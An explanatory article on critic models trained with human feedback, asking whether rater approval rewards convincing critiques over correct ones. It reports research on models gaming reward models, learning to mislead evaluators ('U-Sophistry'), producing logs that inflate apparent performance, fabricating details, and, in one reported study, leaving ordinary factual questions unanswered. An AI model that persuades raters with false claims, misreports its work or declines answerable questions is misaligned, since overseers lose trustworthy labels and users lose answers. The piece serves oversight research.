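# Critic models trained on rater approval: are they rewarded for being convincing or for being correct?

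## What is a critic model, and why would raters' approval be used to train it?

A critic model is a language model that reads a question and another model's answer, then writes comments pointing out flaws in the answer. The comments are for a rater, a person whose judgment of the answer is used to train the model that wrote it. Developers build critics because raters overlook mistakes. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), it explained that ChatGPT's mistakes had become subtler, and so harder for its raters to spot, as the model became more accurate.

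More recently, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often raters are wrong. Human raters judged 3,957 items, including factual questions, reasoning problems and records of AI behaviour that might be deceptive or unsafe. The most common answer among three unaided raters was correct on 62.5% of the items, slightly below the 65.3% that an AI model reached alone. Shi and colleagues had picked datasets on which models scored under 70%, so the raters' figure reflects their accuracy on hard material, where correct ratings are most needed, rather than on their ordinary work.

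When a rater misses a flaw and gives the answer a good mark, training makes similar answers more frequent. If raters tend to miss the same sort of error, training steadily rewards the model for making it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warned that a model might learn this way to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed. The experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) produced models that persuaded evaluators even when the models were wrong.

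### Learning from human judgments

The training method behind this worry is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides it into three steps.

The developers start by collecting judgments. Typically the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a rater records which is better. They then fit a reward model, which is a second model that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y), standing in for the rater's opinion. The usual assumption ties the numbers to the recorded choices like this:

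P(rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than another should win about 88% of the time. Fitting means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last step, the answer model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, without any rater reading them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the answer model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

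Best-of-N is a simpler way to use the same reward model. It samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this selects among answers without changing the model that generates them. It still optimizes for the score, and does so more strongly as N grows.

That pressure is where Goodhart's law comes in, the adage that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize it. A reward model rates some answers too high, and optimization favours exactly those answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels cost too much for the purpose, so they let one large reward model play the human (they named it the gold model), had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, and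 optimized against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score went on climbing. For best-of-N the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized outputs have drifted from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula with N up to 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to N = 60,000, which is a respectable test for a curve chosen by trial.

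Better data postpones the decline. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar experiment and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence developers allow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Beyond K ≈ log M, further optimization risks doing harm.

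More comparisons cannot help with flaws that raters miss. Research on scalable oversight addresses this problem with methods that use AI to help people judge outputs they could not judge well unaided. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the aim as a reliable reward signal where human supervision is scarce or weaker than the system it supervises. A critic is among the simplest of these methods because it changes the procedure only by adding one text for the rater to read.

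### The answer loop and the critique loop

To train an answer model with the help of a critic, developers first have the answer model answer a question. The critic receives the question and the answer and writes comments. In OpenAI's design, each comment is attached to a quoted passage of the answer. A rater reads the answer and the comments, decides which comments to believe, and judges the answer, producing an assisted label. The developers fit a reward model to assisted labels instead of unaided ones, then train the answer model to score well on it. The critic does not change during this process.

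If the critic is good, raters mark down errors they would otherwise have let through, and the answer model is no longer rewarded for making them. Whether this produces a better answer model has been assumed more than tested. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), who introduced CriticGPT in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, would ideally have compared answer models trained with and without critic-assisted labels. They judged this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better answer models. They also noted that it might not, because critics may remove some human biases from the labels but introduce new, consistent ones.

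McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train the critic itself. They sampled several critiques of the same answer and had contractors rank them. They then fitted a reward model to the rankings and optimized the critic against it. Saunders and colleagues had trained their critic to imitate critiques that people wrote. They used a lighter version of the same idea, sampling N critiques and keeping the one with the highest predicted helpfulness.

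OpenAI's contractors used separate seven-point scales to rate whether a critique contained a nitpick, whether it contained a fake problem, whether it missed anything severe, and how good it was overall. The reward model learned to predict the overall ranking. OpenAI told the contractors to favour accurate critiques in that ranking, so accuracy counted, but only to the extent that the contractors could recognise it.

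### Three comments on one function

One of the tasks in the CriticGPT paper asks for a Python function that opens a file and refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. Cut down to its core, ChatGPT's solution works like this:

```python
import os

def get_file_object(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError
    return open(full, "r")
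```

Suppose that a critic attaches three comments to it.

The first comment is that the test compares only the opening characters of the path, so a file in a neighbouring directory named /safedir_backup gets through. This is true, and the flaw defeats the purpose of the function. CriticGPT made essentially this point. The critique is valid, meaning that it identifies a real flaw and does not misstate how serious it is.

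The next comment is that the function opens files only for reading, so it can't help a caller who wants to write. This is also true, but it is a nitpick because the task did not mention writing. CriticGPT made the same comment and suggested that the limitation could create vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues note that the critic overstated the severity of its lesser points here. Exaggerating a nitpick in this way makes it inaccurate.

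The last comment, invented for this illustration, is that an attacker can use the two dots in /safedir/../etc/passwd to get out of the directory. Attacks of this kind are well known, but here the critic has hallucinated the flaw. `abspath` reduces the path to /etc/passwd before the comparison, so the function refuses it.

The example shows why it helps to distinguish three quantities. V(c) is the validity of a comment c, which depends only on the answer and on what the comment asserts. A(c) is approval, the score a rater gives, which may differ between raters or for the same rater at different times. Â(c) is predicted approval, the reward model's estimate of A(c). Optimization in the critique loop increases Â, and it affects V only to the extent that Â follows A and A follows V.

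For the comment about the two dots, V is zero, and A depends on whether the rater knows what `abspath` does. If most raters do not know and give the comment high marks, collecting more ratings will make Â a better estimate of those marks, but the comment will still be false. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Aouad and colleagues, the gold model takes the place of the human and counts as correct by definition, so their curves measure the distance between Â and A, not the distance between A and V.

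Another complication is that raters usually score a whole critique rather than each comment. McAleese and colleagues ask the reader to compare a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim with one that contains two small quibbles and no errors. The first is arguably more useful, and the second is more truthful. Raters who give a single overall score have to decide which matters more, and the critic learns from their decision.

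### Why approval and not truth

Developers could instead reward V directly, which is easy when a short program can check the critique. Saunders and colleagues also trained critics on artificial problems of this kind, such as adding two six-digit numbers, where a critique has to name a wrong digit and give its correct value. Developers already train answer models in a comparable way on problems whose answers a program can verify, and Lambert describes this as a newer kind of training used alongside RLHF. But rewarding V directly requires a list of the true flaws or a procedure for producing one. No such list exists for a summary, a piece of advice or a long program with vague requirements. If it did, the rater could use it and would hardly need a critic.

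Lambert contrasts asking someone which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, which can only elicit a preference, with asking who the president of the United States is, which has a right answer. RLHF suits the poems because the preference is what developers want to capture. Whether a function lets an attacker out of /safedir is a matter of fact, like the name of the president, but on open-ended tasks developers have nowhere to look up whether a critique is correct, so they use raters' preferences instead.

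Rating critiques is also generally quicker than the main alternative, which is to have people write critiques for the critic to imitate. Contractors in the CriticGPT study took a median of about fifty minutes to write one. Training on ratings can teach a critic to find flaws that the rater would have missed, while imitation mostly teaches it to find what the human writers found.

Training a critic on raters' approval rests on an assumption that Saunders and colleagues state openly, that judging the assistance is easier than judging the answer. For example, they say that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. The /safedir_backup comment fits this assumption. A programmer might read past the faulty line many times, but could confirm the problem with a minute's thought once somebody pointed it out. The comment about the two dots is harder to judge, because refuting it takes knowledge that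 the comment does not include. McAleese and colleagues recognized this difficulty and wrote that contractors may struggle to validate critiques that make obscure claims. They planted known bugs in most of the training answers so that raters would have at least one true flaw to check each critique against. OpenAI nonetheless reported that raters sometimes mislabel answers after seeing a hallucinated flaw.

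Jan Leike, who managed the team that built CriticGPT, said in a talk entitled *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the team trained the critic to be helpful, but cared less about helpfulness itself than about whether it would make the judges more accurate. Helpfulness here means what raters report when they compare critiques, and OpenAI drew those raters from the same pool of contractors that it used to train ChatGPT. The critic was meant to help them because they could not always tell a correct answer from one that merely looked correct. If they have the same trouble with critiques, then training the critic on their approval has the same fault that the critic was built to repair.

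## How can approval reward a convincing critique over a correct one?

Raters can test a critique's comments by running the code, looking up a library function or rereading the source, but they rarely have time to test them all. They judge the rest by how convincing they sound, and the critic's training treats both kinds of judgment the same.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found signs of such shortcuts in crowdworkers' judgments of ordinary model answers. One group scored 900 outputs for overall quality, and another marked specific errors in the same outputs. Refusing to answer lowered an output's score the most, while factual errors, which take effort to check, lowered it much less.

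In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with the researchers' own careful annotations. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text was assertive. They marked more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the careful annotations showed fewer in the cautious outputs.

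Citations are another way to see how much readers check, since anyone can open a source and see whether it supports the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' votes between language models that search the web. An answer gained almost as much from irrelevant citations (a coefficient of 0.27) as from citations that supported its claims (0.29).

Suppose a critic writes four critiques of one answer, and the most confidently worded one makes a false claim. The rater doesn't check the claim and ranks that critique first. The reward model learns to give similar text a higher score, and reinforcement learning makes the critic more likely to produce it. No step requires an intent to deceive. The update uses only the text and its score, so it would push the critic in the same direction even if the critic had no information about raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* calls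 the result "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for unintended.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a similar drift in small models that answer questions. They trained reward models on preferences from larger reward models, not from people, and none of the trained reward models could verify facts. One of them, built on the Qwen family, scored invented details above admitting uncertainty. Models optimized against it made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before optimization. Another, built on the Llama family, gave high scores to displays of diligence. Models optimized against it invented details in only 17% and 30% of tests, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up.

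### Three forms

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their method with a function that should return n separate empty lists:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

A contractor plants a bug by changing the second line to `return [[]] * n`, which repeats a single list n times, so an edit to one entry changes all of them. A critic that comments "this creates multiple references to the same list" is right about this version, but would be inventing a flaw if it made the same comment about the original function. A rater who remembers that Python has this trap, but not which expression triggers it, has some reason to approve the comment in either case.

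The second form is overstated severity. A critic could make the true but minor point that `n_lists` is not a very descriptive name, then add that the name will lead other programmers to misuse the function and corrupt shared data. The rater can see immediately that the name is vague, and may then believe the prediction, which nobody can check in a minute.

In the third form, the critic writes a list long enough that something in it is likely to look right. It might complain about the name, the missing documentation, negative values of n, memory use, type hints and thread safety. If each comment independently has a 30% chance of striking the rater as a serious find, the chance that at least one of the six does is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. Raters can counter this by marking down padding, and OpenAI told its contractors to favour concise critiques, but McAleese and colleagues still found that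 longer critiques were more likely to contain hallucinated flaws and nitpicks. Language models may also favour critiques that seem thorough. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) describes critics trained on a language model's preferences between critiques. Their critiques were often richer in analysis but vague in their suggestions, and occasionally wrong.

### A small model of checking

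The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A critique makes one claim. The rater checks it with chance c, approves it if it is true and rejects it if it is false. Without a check, the rater approves a true claim with chance a_T and a false one with chance a_F. The expected approval is then

true critique: c + (1 − c)a_T

false critique: (1 − c)a_F

The false critique scores higher when a_F − a_T exceeds c/(1 − c). The scores below use a_T = 0.5 and a_F = 0.8, so false claims look better to a rater who doesn't check. The last two columns also assume that the rater's check gives the right verdict only 80% of the time.

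| Chance of checking | True critique | False critique | True, 80% reliable check | False, 80% reliable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

If checks are perfect, the true critique starts to earn more approval than the false one when c is about 0.23. If raters check at least half of all claims, the false critique can't earn more, because a_F − a_T is never more than 1.

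When checks are unreliable, raters have to check more often for the true critique to win. If a check is right with chance r, the false critique wins when a_F − a_T > c(2r − 1)/(1 − c). At r = 0.8, the true critique starts to win at c = 0.33 instead of 0.23, and at r = 0.5, no amount of checking helps. Checks can also fail more often in one direction than the other. For example, even a careful programmer may fail to reproduce a rare timing bug and reject the comment that correctly reported it.

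Under the model's assumptions, raters are also equally likely to check true and false claims. If they instead check 30% of true claims but only 10% of false ones, perhaps because the false ones concern an obscure library, the false critique scores higher, 0.72 to 0.65. Training could push a critic towards such claims simply because they fail less often.

If a_F equals a_T, the true critique wins at any positive c, and with no checking the two tie. Training therefore spreads an error only if the false version looks better, not merely because the error goes unnoticed. In a similar result from Wang and colleagues, reward models gave answers about the same score whether or not they adopted a user's wrong suggestion, and the tendency of the models being trained to follow such suggestions stayed roughly unchanged.

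One reason to expect a_F to be larger at least some of the time is that a false critique can describe any flaw, while a true one is limited to flaws the answer has, which may be dull or awkward to explain. The most impressive claim available about an answer will therefore often be false.

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, rare audits with severe penalties improved a model less than frequent audits with mild ones, even though the expected penalty was the same. They audited a random fraction of outputs, replacing the score with a more reliable one and subtracting a penalty if the original score was inflated. AI judges preferred the final model's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% when 2% of outputs were audited with severe penalties, and 71.4% when 20% were audited with mild ones. Wang and colleagues attributed part of the difference to noise, because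 under rare audits a few heavily penalized outputs dominated each training update. Frequent audits also added more of the reliable scores to training, though a control run without penalties suggested that this explains little of the gain.

### Why more optimization can make it worse

Sustained optimization amplifies whichever kind of critique, true or false, has even a small lead in expected approval. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses a standard idealization of optimization, which multiplies the probability of each output by e^(ts), where s is its score and t is the strength of optimization. Suppose 10% of a critic's critiques are false at the start and raters check with c = 0.2, so that false critiques lead by 0.04. The false share rises to 45% at t = 50 and 86% at t = 100. With c = 0.3, true critiques lead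 by 0.09 instead, and the false share falls to about 0.1% at t = 50.

That calculation takes the raters' approval as the score. A real critic trains on a reward model's prediction of approval, and the prediction has errors of its own. Gao and colleagues measured the cost of those errors with a gold model of 6 billion parameters and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion. Besides the best-of-N curve, d(α − βd), they fitted one for reinforcement learning:

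R(d) = d(α − β log d)

For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so it declines more gradually than for best-of-N. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope would be infinite. Reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so the same value of d does not mean the same amount of optimization for both methods.

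They interpret the two constants, α and β, as reflecting different failures. Part of any proxy's score is noise, so selecting for a high score partly selects for noise that happens to raise it. If noise and true quality are normally distributed with equal variance, half of each gain in proxy score is a gain in true quality. This effect, reflected in α, makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but cannot make it fall. They attribute the fall, reflected in β, mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond the lengths found there. The β term shrank as the proxies grew.

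Later work has confirmed the initial rise more firmly than the fall or the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. A curve with the best-of-N form fit about as well, so that data is not enough to choose between the two.

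Choi and colleagues derived the best-of-N form mathematically for weak optimization and tested its predictions against repeated human ratings of summaries, machine translations and other texts. The predictions were more accurate than those based on how well the proxy tracks human quality on average. Human ratings are better evidence than another model's verdicts, but these cover only KL divergences up to 0.10. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes as an upper bound. It gives 0.19 for picking the better of just two outputs. Gao and colleagues tested divergences up to about 10. The human ratings therefore support the shape of the curve near its start but do not cover the region where a decline would show.

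In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, so a fall is not inevitable. Their training penalized drift from the starting model, as is common practice. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that such a penalty acts much like stopping training early. But the proxy score kept rising, and by the end of training 41% to 66% of its gain was not matched by a gain in the gold score. The rest was real improvement. A developer who followed only the proxy score could not have told when the improvement stopped.

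### Fooling the reward model and fooling the rater

The curves from Gao and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues describe the gap between predicted approval Â and approval A. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of an error in Â. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the model under training exploited this until the run collapsed, although anyone reading the output would have noticed the problem.

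Such errors seem to be common. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers that differ in one surface feature and found that the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. On average, these features correlated positively with the models' scores (+0.36) and slightly negatively with human preference (−0.12). A critic trained on such a reward model would learn habits that its own raters dislike.

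New ratings can correct this. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model k times, over the same total distance d, should raise the final gold score by βd log k. They did not test this formula, which assumes that α and β stay constant from round to round.

Fresh ratings don't correct the raters' own errors, because the same raters will make them again. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this second source of overoptimization. Their example is a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Random mistakes are a smaller problem because, unlike shared ones, they average out. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed about a third of their labels, the gain still grew with the amount of data in much the same way.

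*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* argues that fooling only the reward model is easier and less harmful than fooling people as well. It is easier because the model trains on the reward model's scores, never on the evaluator's own reaction to its new outputs. It is less harmful because people can reject a bad output once they recognize it. The more closely a reward model imitates its raters, including their weaknesses, the more of the tricks that fool it will also fool people. Improving the reward model therefore brings its score Â closer to the raters' approval A, but also makes it reward the critic more precisely for claims that raters wrongly believe.

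*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows how this can happen even when the reward model has no fault. In its examples, an agent works in a computer terminal and the human evaluator sees only a log of the output. Training can teach the agent to produce logs that make the evaluator overestimate its performance, which is called deceptive inflation. If the evaluator is too sceptical, the agent can instead learn to produce wordy logs that serve only to prevent underestimation, which is called overjustification. Raters who judge a critique by reading the code without running it are in a similar position. By analogy, a critic could learn to invent flaws if its raters are credulous, or to give more proof than a sound point needs if they are suspicious.

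Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of error in a trained critic by showing its highest-scoring critiques to new raters and having experts with ample time verify the same critiques. If the new raters dislike the critiques, the error was in the reward model. If the raters approve but the experts find the claims false, the critic has learned to exploit the raters.

### When checking is cheap

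In the table above, training for approval favours true claims once raters check often enough, and true claims are often easy to support. A critic that comments on `[[]] * n` can add two lines of code that change one entry and print the whole list, so the rater can run them and see the bug. Nobody can supply a working demonstration of the same flaw in the original function. Once raters expect demonstrations, a claim without one looks weaker even to those who don't check, so demonstrations lower a_F as well as raising c.

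Some raters seem to check citations. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform where users compare answers to questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Length also swayed them less than it swayed Search Arena's users (coefficients of 0.141 and 0.33). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found that human judges of research answers preferred fewer total citations and penalized mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list. Judges can spot such a mismatch without opening any sources, so it is about the easiest check to make. SciArena's users may also know their subject better than people who vote on general web searches, but the comparison does not show why the two groups differ.

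Help that is usually right can make people more accurate on average, even if they don't check it much. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who read a model's explanation judged factual claims more accurately than people without help, and spent less time than those who read retrieved passages. When the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people without help.

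The planted bugs in CriticGPT's training made critiques even easier to check. The contractor who ranked the critiques had usually inserted the bug and written an explanation of it, so they could tell with almost no effort whether a critique had found it. When McAleese and colleagues collected rankings on unmodified answers instead, contractors agreed with one another less and the resulting critics performed worse. But a planted bug brings c close to 1 only for comments about that bug. The contractor has to check any other claim in the critique in the ordinary way or judge it by how it reads.

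## Does a critic reduce the pressure on human judgment or only move it?

When raters believe a critic's false comment, the error can pass into the label they give with the critic's help, and then into the training of the answer model. A critic might therefore only move the problem, so that raters' errors enter the labels through the critique instead of the answer.

1. Raters make errors that a model can learn to exploit. This is false on tasks where raters are almost always right, or where their errors follow no pattern.
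2. Developers reward the critic according to the same raters' judgments of its critiques. This is false if they reward something else, such as finding planted bugs, or if better-informed people rate the critiques.
3. Under that reward, the critic learns to exploit the raters' errors. This is false if people who misjudge answers can still judge critiques of them, or if developers stop optimizing early enough.
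4. The critic's comments change the raters' verdicts on answers. This is false if raters ignore the comments, or verify each one before acting on it.
5. Developers train the answer model on those verdicts. This is false if they use the critic only for other purposes, such as helping programmers review finished code.

There is good evidence that critics change raters' verdicts. Saunders and colleagues asked raters to find flaws in model-written summaries. Raters without help found fault with 54% of the summaries and gave them an average score of 5.6 out of 7. Raters who also saw eight of the model's own critiques found fault with 78% and gave an average of 4.9. The critic had learned from the same pool of raters, and Saunders and colleagues describe this as a way of using the model to make those raters more careful.

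Even if all five premises are true, assisted labels may still be better than unaided ones. The premises explain how errors could get into the labels, but not how many would.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about AI agents that do safety research and the people who review it, but much of its reasoning also applies to critics. Its main concern is tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If developers train models for approval on such tasks, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers are unlikely to catch.

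### Recognizing an objection and finding one

The main reply to the argument accepts that raters misjudge answers but denies that they misjudge critiques to the same extent. Leike takes this position in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, arguing that evaluating an AI system's work should be easier than producing it, that help from an AI assistant makes the evaluation easier still, and that this help is itself easier to evaluate.

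Saunders and colleagues give an example in which raters know too little to label programs correctly but can still judge a critique. Suppose many programs share a security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. Raters will wrongly label these programs safe, and a model trained on the labels will not learn to avoid the vulnerability. But a critic might describe it, and a programmer who had never heard of it might be able to confirm that it is real.

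They support the reply with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. The analogy, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced in 2018, treats the rater as a computer with limited time and the model as one with unlimited time. On its own, the limited computer can solve only problems that can be solved quickly, but if the unlimited one proposes solutions, the limited one only has to check them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike and five colleagues, uses the example of a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once. Finding such a trip can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed one is quick. In ordinary RLHF, the model likewise proposes an answer and the rater checks it.

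For many answers there is no such quick check. A program can work on every input that the rater tries and fail on one that the rater didn't think of. To accept the program with confidence, the rater would need to know that no valid objection to it exists. In symbols, the problem is to find an answer a for which

∀c ¬R(a, c)

where R(a, c) means that the rater recognizes c as a valid objection to a. The rater can't go through every possible critique c, but a sufficiently strong critic can search for the best one. If even that one fails, the rater can accept the answer. The rater therefore needs to recognize a good objection, but never has to find one. Saunders and colleagues point out that a critic of critiques would extend the method to a still harder class of problems, again without asking the rater to do more than recognize a good objection.

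The analogy assumes that the rater's check R is always right. Eloquence can sway a person, unlike a computer running a correct procedure. With a fallible rater, even a sound answer can fail the condition "for every critique", because the rater only has to accept one false objection. Suppose raters wrongly accept one false objection in a thousand. A critic that could choose among 3,000 independent false objections, and could predict which ones the rater would accept, would find at least one about 95% of the time.

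Refuting a false objection can take more work than confirming a true one. A single input that breaks a program proves that a bug exists, but to refute an alleged bug, the rater may have to rule out every input. Confirming a bug is plausibly easier than finding one when the reports are ordinary ones, which mostly come from people trying to be right. But training a critic on approval selects for claims that pass the rater's check, and those may be much harder to judge.

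Saunders and colleagues list other limits. For some tasks, no form of assistance is easier to evaluate than the task itself. For example, a question about how to solve climate change may lead to complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. On matters of taste, where raters want different things, every answer may be open to a valid objection.

They also caution that their raters needed at most about ten minutes to judge a summary, so the benefits of assistance may not carry over to harder work. Their critic learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning, so it was unlikely to write anything that no rater would have written. The encouraging results therefore come from a critic that had little opportunity to discover new ways of exploiting raters. Even with this critic, raters agreed about critiques no more often than about answers, which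 is surprising if critiques are much easier to judge.

OpenAI tested whether its code critic made people's judgments more accurate. People compared a passing and a failing solution to a programming task and tried to identify the flawed one without running the code or writing tests. They did better on average with the critic's help, but the difference was small enough that it could have been noise. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a critic built on a stronger model would show a clearer effect.

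### An example with 100 answers

Suppose raters judge 100 answers, 30 flawed and 70 sound. The numbers below are invented and compare raters working alone, with an accurate critic, and with a merely persuasive one.

| | Flawed answers caught | Sound answers rejected | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 12 | 4 | 22 |
| Accurate critic | 21 | 6 | 15 |
| Persuasive critic | 21 | 20 | 29 |

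The wrong labels are the flawed answers raters miss plus the sound ones they reject. Without a critic, raters miss 18 flawed answers and reject 4 sound ones, for a total of 22. The accurate critic reduces the total to 15, and the persuasive one raises it to 29. But raters catch 21 flawed answers with either critic, so a developer who counted only the flawed answers caught could not tell the critics apart. A developer who counted the objections raters accepted might prefer the persuasive critic.

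Saunders and colleagues faced this problem when they counted the critiques that assisted raters accepted. An accepted critique could be a valid critique of a poor summary or a misleading critique of a good one. They therefore had people write summaries with a hidden flaw and record the flaw, so they could check whether other raters found it.

The number of wrong labels does not determine which labels are better for training. Raters without a critic accept 94% of the sound answers and 60% of the flawed ones, a difference of 34 points. With the persuasive critic, they accept 71% and 30%, a difference of 41 points. If the 20 sound answers they reject with this critic are a random selection, training on these labels would favour sound answers by a wider margin than training on the unaided labels. With the accurate critic, the difference is 61 points.

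The harm is greater if the wrongly rejected answers have something in common. Suppose that 25 of the sound answers use a correct but unfamiliar library function, and that training has rewarded the critic for calling the function unsafe because raters believe the claim. If all 20 wrongly rejected answers are among these 25, raters accept only 20% of the sound answers that use the function. They accept 30% of the flawed answers, so training would favor flawed answers over sound ones that use the function.

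If the nine flaws that raters still miss all involve timing, and they catch every other kind, training does not penalize the answer model for timing bugs. The model might even learn to produce more designs that contain them, if those designs are easier to write.

Collecting more labels would not help, because raters would keep rejecting the same sound answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that an oversight method can overcome noise in human judgments by sampling enough of them, but it must also be robust to systematic error.

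Asking several raters about each answer has the same limitation. If three raters are each wrong 29% of the time and err independently, their majority will be wrong only about 20% of the time. But they may well make the same mistake if they all read the same persuasive comment. A critic that comments on every answer can therefore turn scattered human errors into consistent ones, a risk that McAleese and colleagues also recognized.

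The difference between random and consistent errors may also explain a disappointing result from Saunders and colleagues, who tried to automatically identify the honest summary in pairs where the other was deliberately misleading. A score based on raters' verdicts about summaries did better than the predicted helpfulness of the best critique, however many critiques they sampled. On this task, learning from people's judgments of critiques gave a worse signal than learning from their judgments of answers.

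They suggest that the raters' mistakes about summaries may have come mostly from carelessness, which averages out in training and leaves little for critiques to correct. They expected critiques to help more where raters' verdicts on answers are systematically biased. Another possibility is that the helpfulness score favoured nitpicks over serious flaws.

### Critics of critics

If raters have trouble judging critiques, developers could train another model to help them. Saunders and colleagues suggest such "critiquers of critiquers" as a next step. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed the general method, called recursive reward modeling. Developers first train a model A₁ on a task that people can evaluate without help. They then use A₁ to help people evaluate A₂, A₂ to help them evaluate A₃, and so on. To train a model that writes fantasy novels, for example, developers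 might first train assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. A person could then judge a novel without reading all of it.

The method requires each assistant's task to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps evaluate. The assistants must also cover every important aspect of the result, because the new model may change any neglected aspect in undesirable ways. Leike and his co-authors suggest that one model could propose how to divide up an evaluation while another looks for omissions.

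The false comment about the two dots in /safedir/../etc/passwd shows how another critic could help. A second critic could suggest that the rater run this line:

```python
print(os.path.abspath("/safedir/../etc/passwd"))
```

The output is /etc/passwd, which does not start with /safedir. Any rater can now check this in seconds. If the original comment had alleged a rare timing bug, the second critic might only have been able to offer another argument, which the rater would have to judge in much the same way as the comment.

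Leike and his co-authors leave open whether mistakes accumulate from one model to the next or become smaller. A simple equation makes the alternatives clearer. Let e_k be the error rate of the labels that train model A_k, m the rate of new errors at each level, and s the amount of error at one level that each unit of error at the level before causes. Then

e_k = m + s · e_(k−1)

Suppose m and the error rate of the first model's labels are both 3%. If s is 0.5, the error rate is 4.5% for the second model and 5.25% for the third, and it never exceeds 6%. If s is 1, it rises by 3 points at every level and reaches 15% for the fifth model. If s is 1.5, it reaches about 24% for the fourth. In practice m would probably rise too, because the tasks become harder.

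Leike and his co-authors suggest using groups of models, or training models to look for and counteract mistakes, to make the process self-correcting. They argue that if the accumulation of mistakes is bounded and each round of training produces an aligned model, one could use a kind of mathematical induction to show that the whole series of models is aligned.

Training every level on approval could keep s high. If raters find a false claim convincing, the second critic can earn their approval by endorsing it. The premises of the relocation argument then hold again one level up. More levels help only if the raters' task eventually becomes so easy that they make few errors a critic could exploit.

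Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging becomes easier at higher levels. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice exam questions. At the next level, a participant read two people's answers and reasoning, criticized them and gave an answer of their own. Another participant then read two of these critiques and did the same. On high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% one level higher. Participants spent about fifteen minutes per question at every level.

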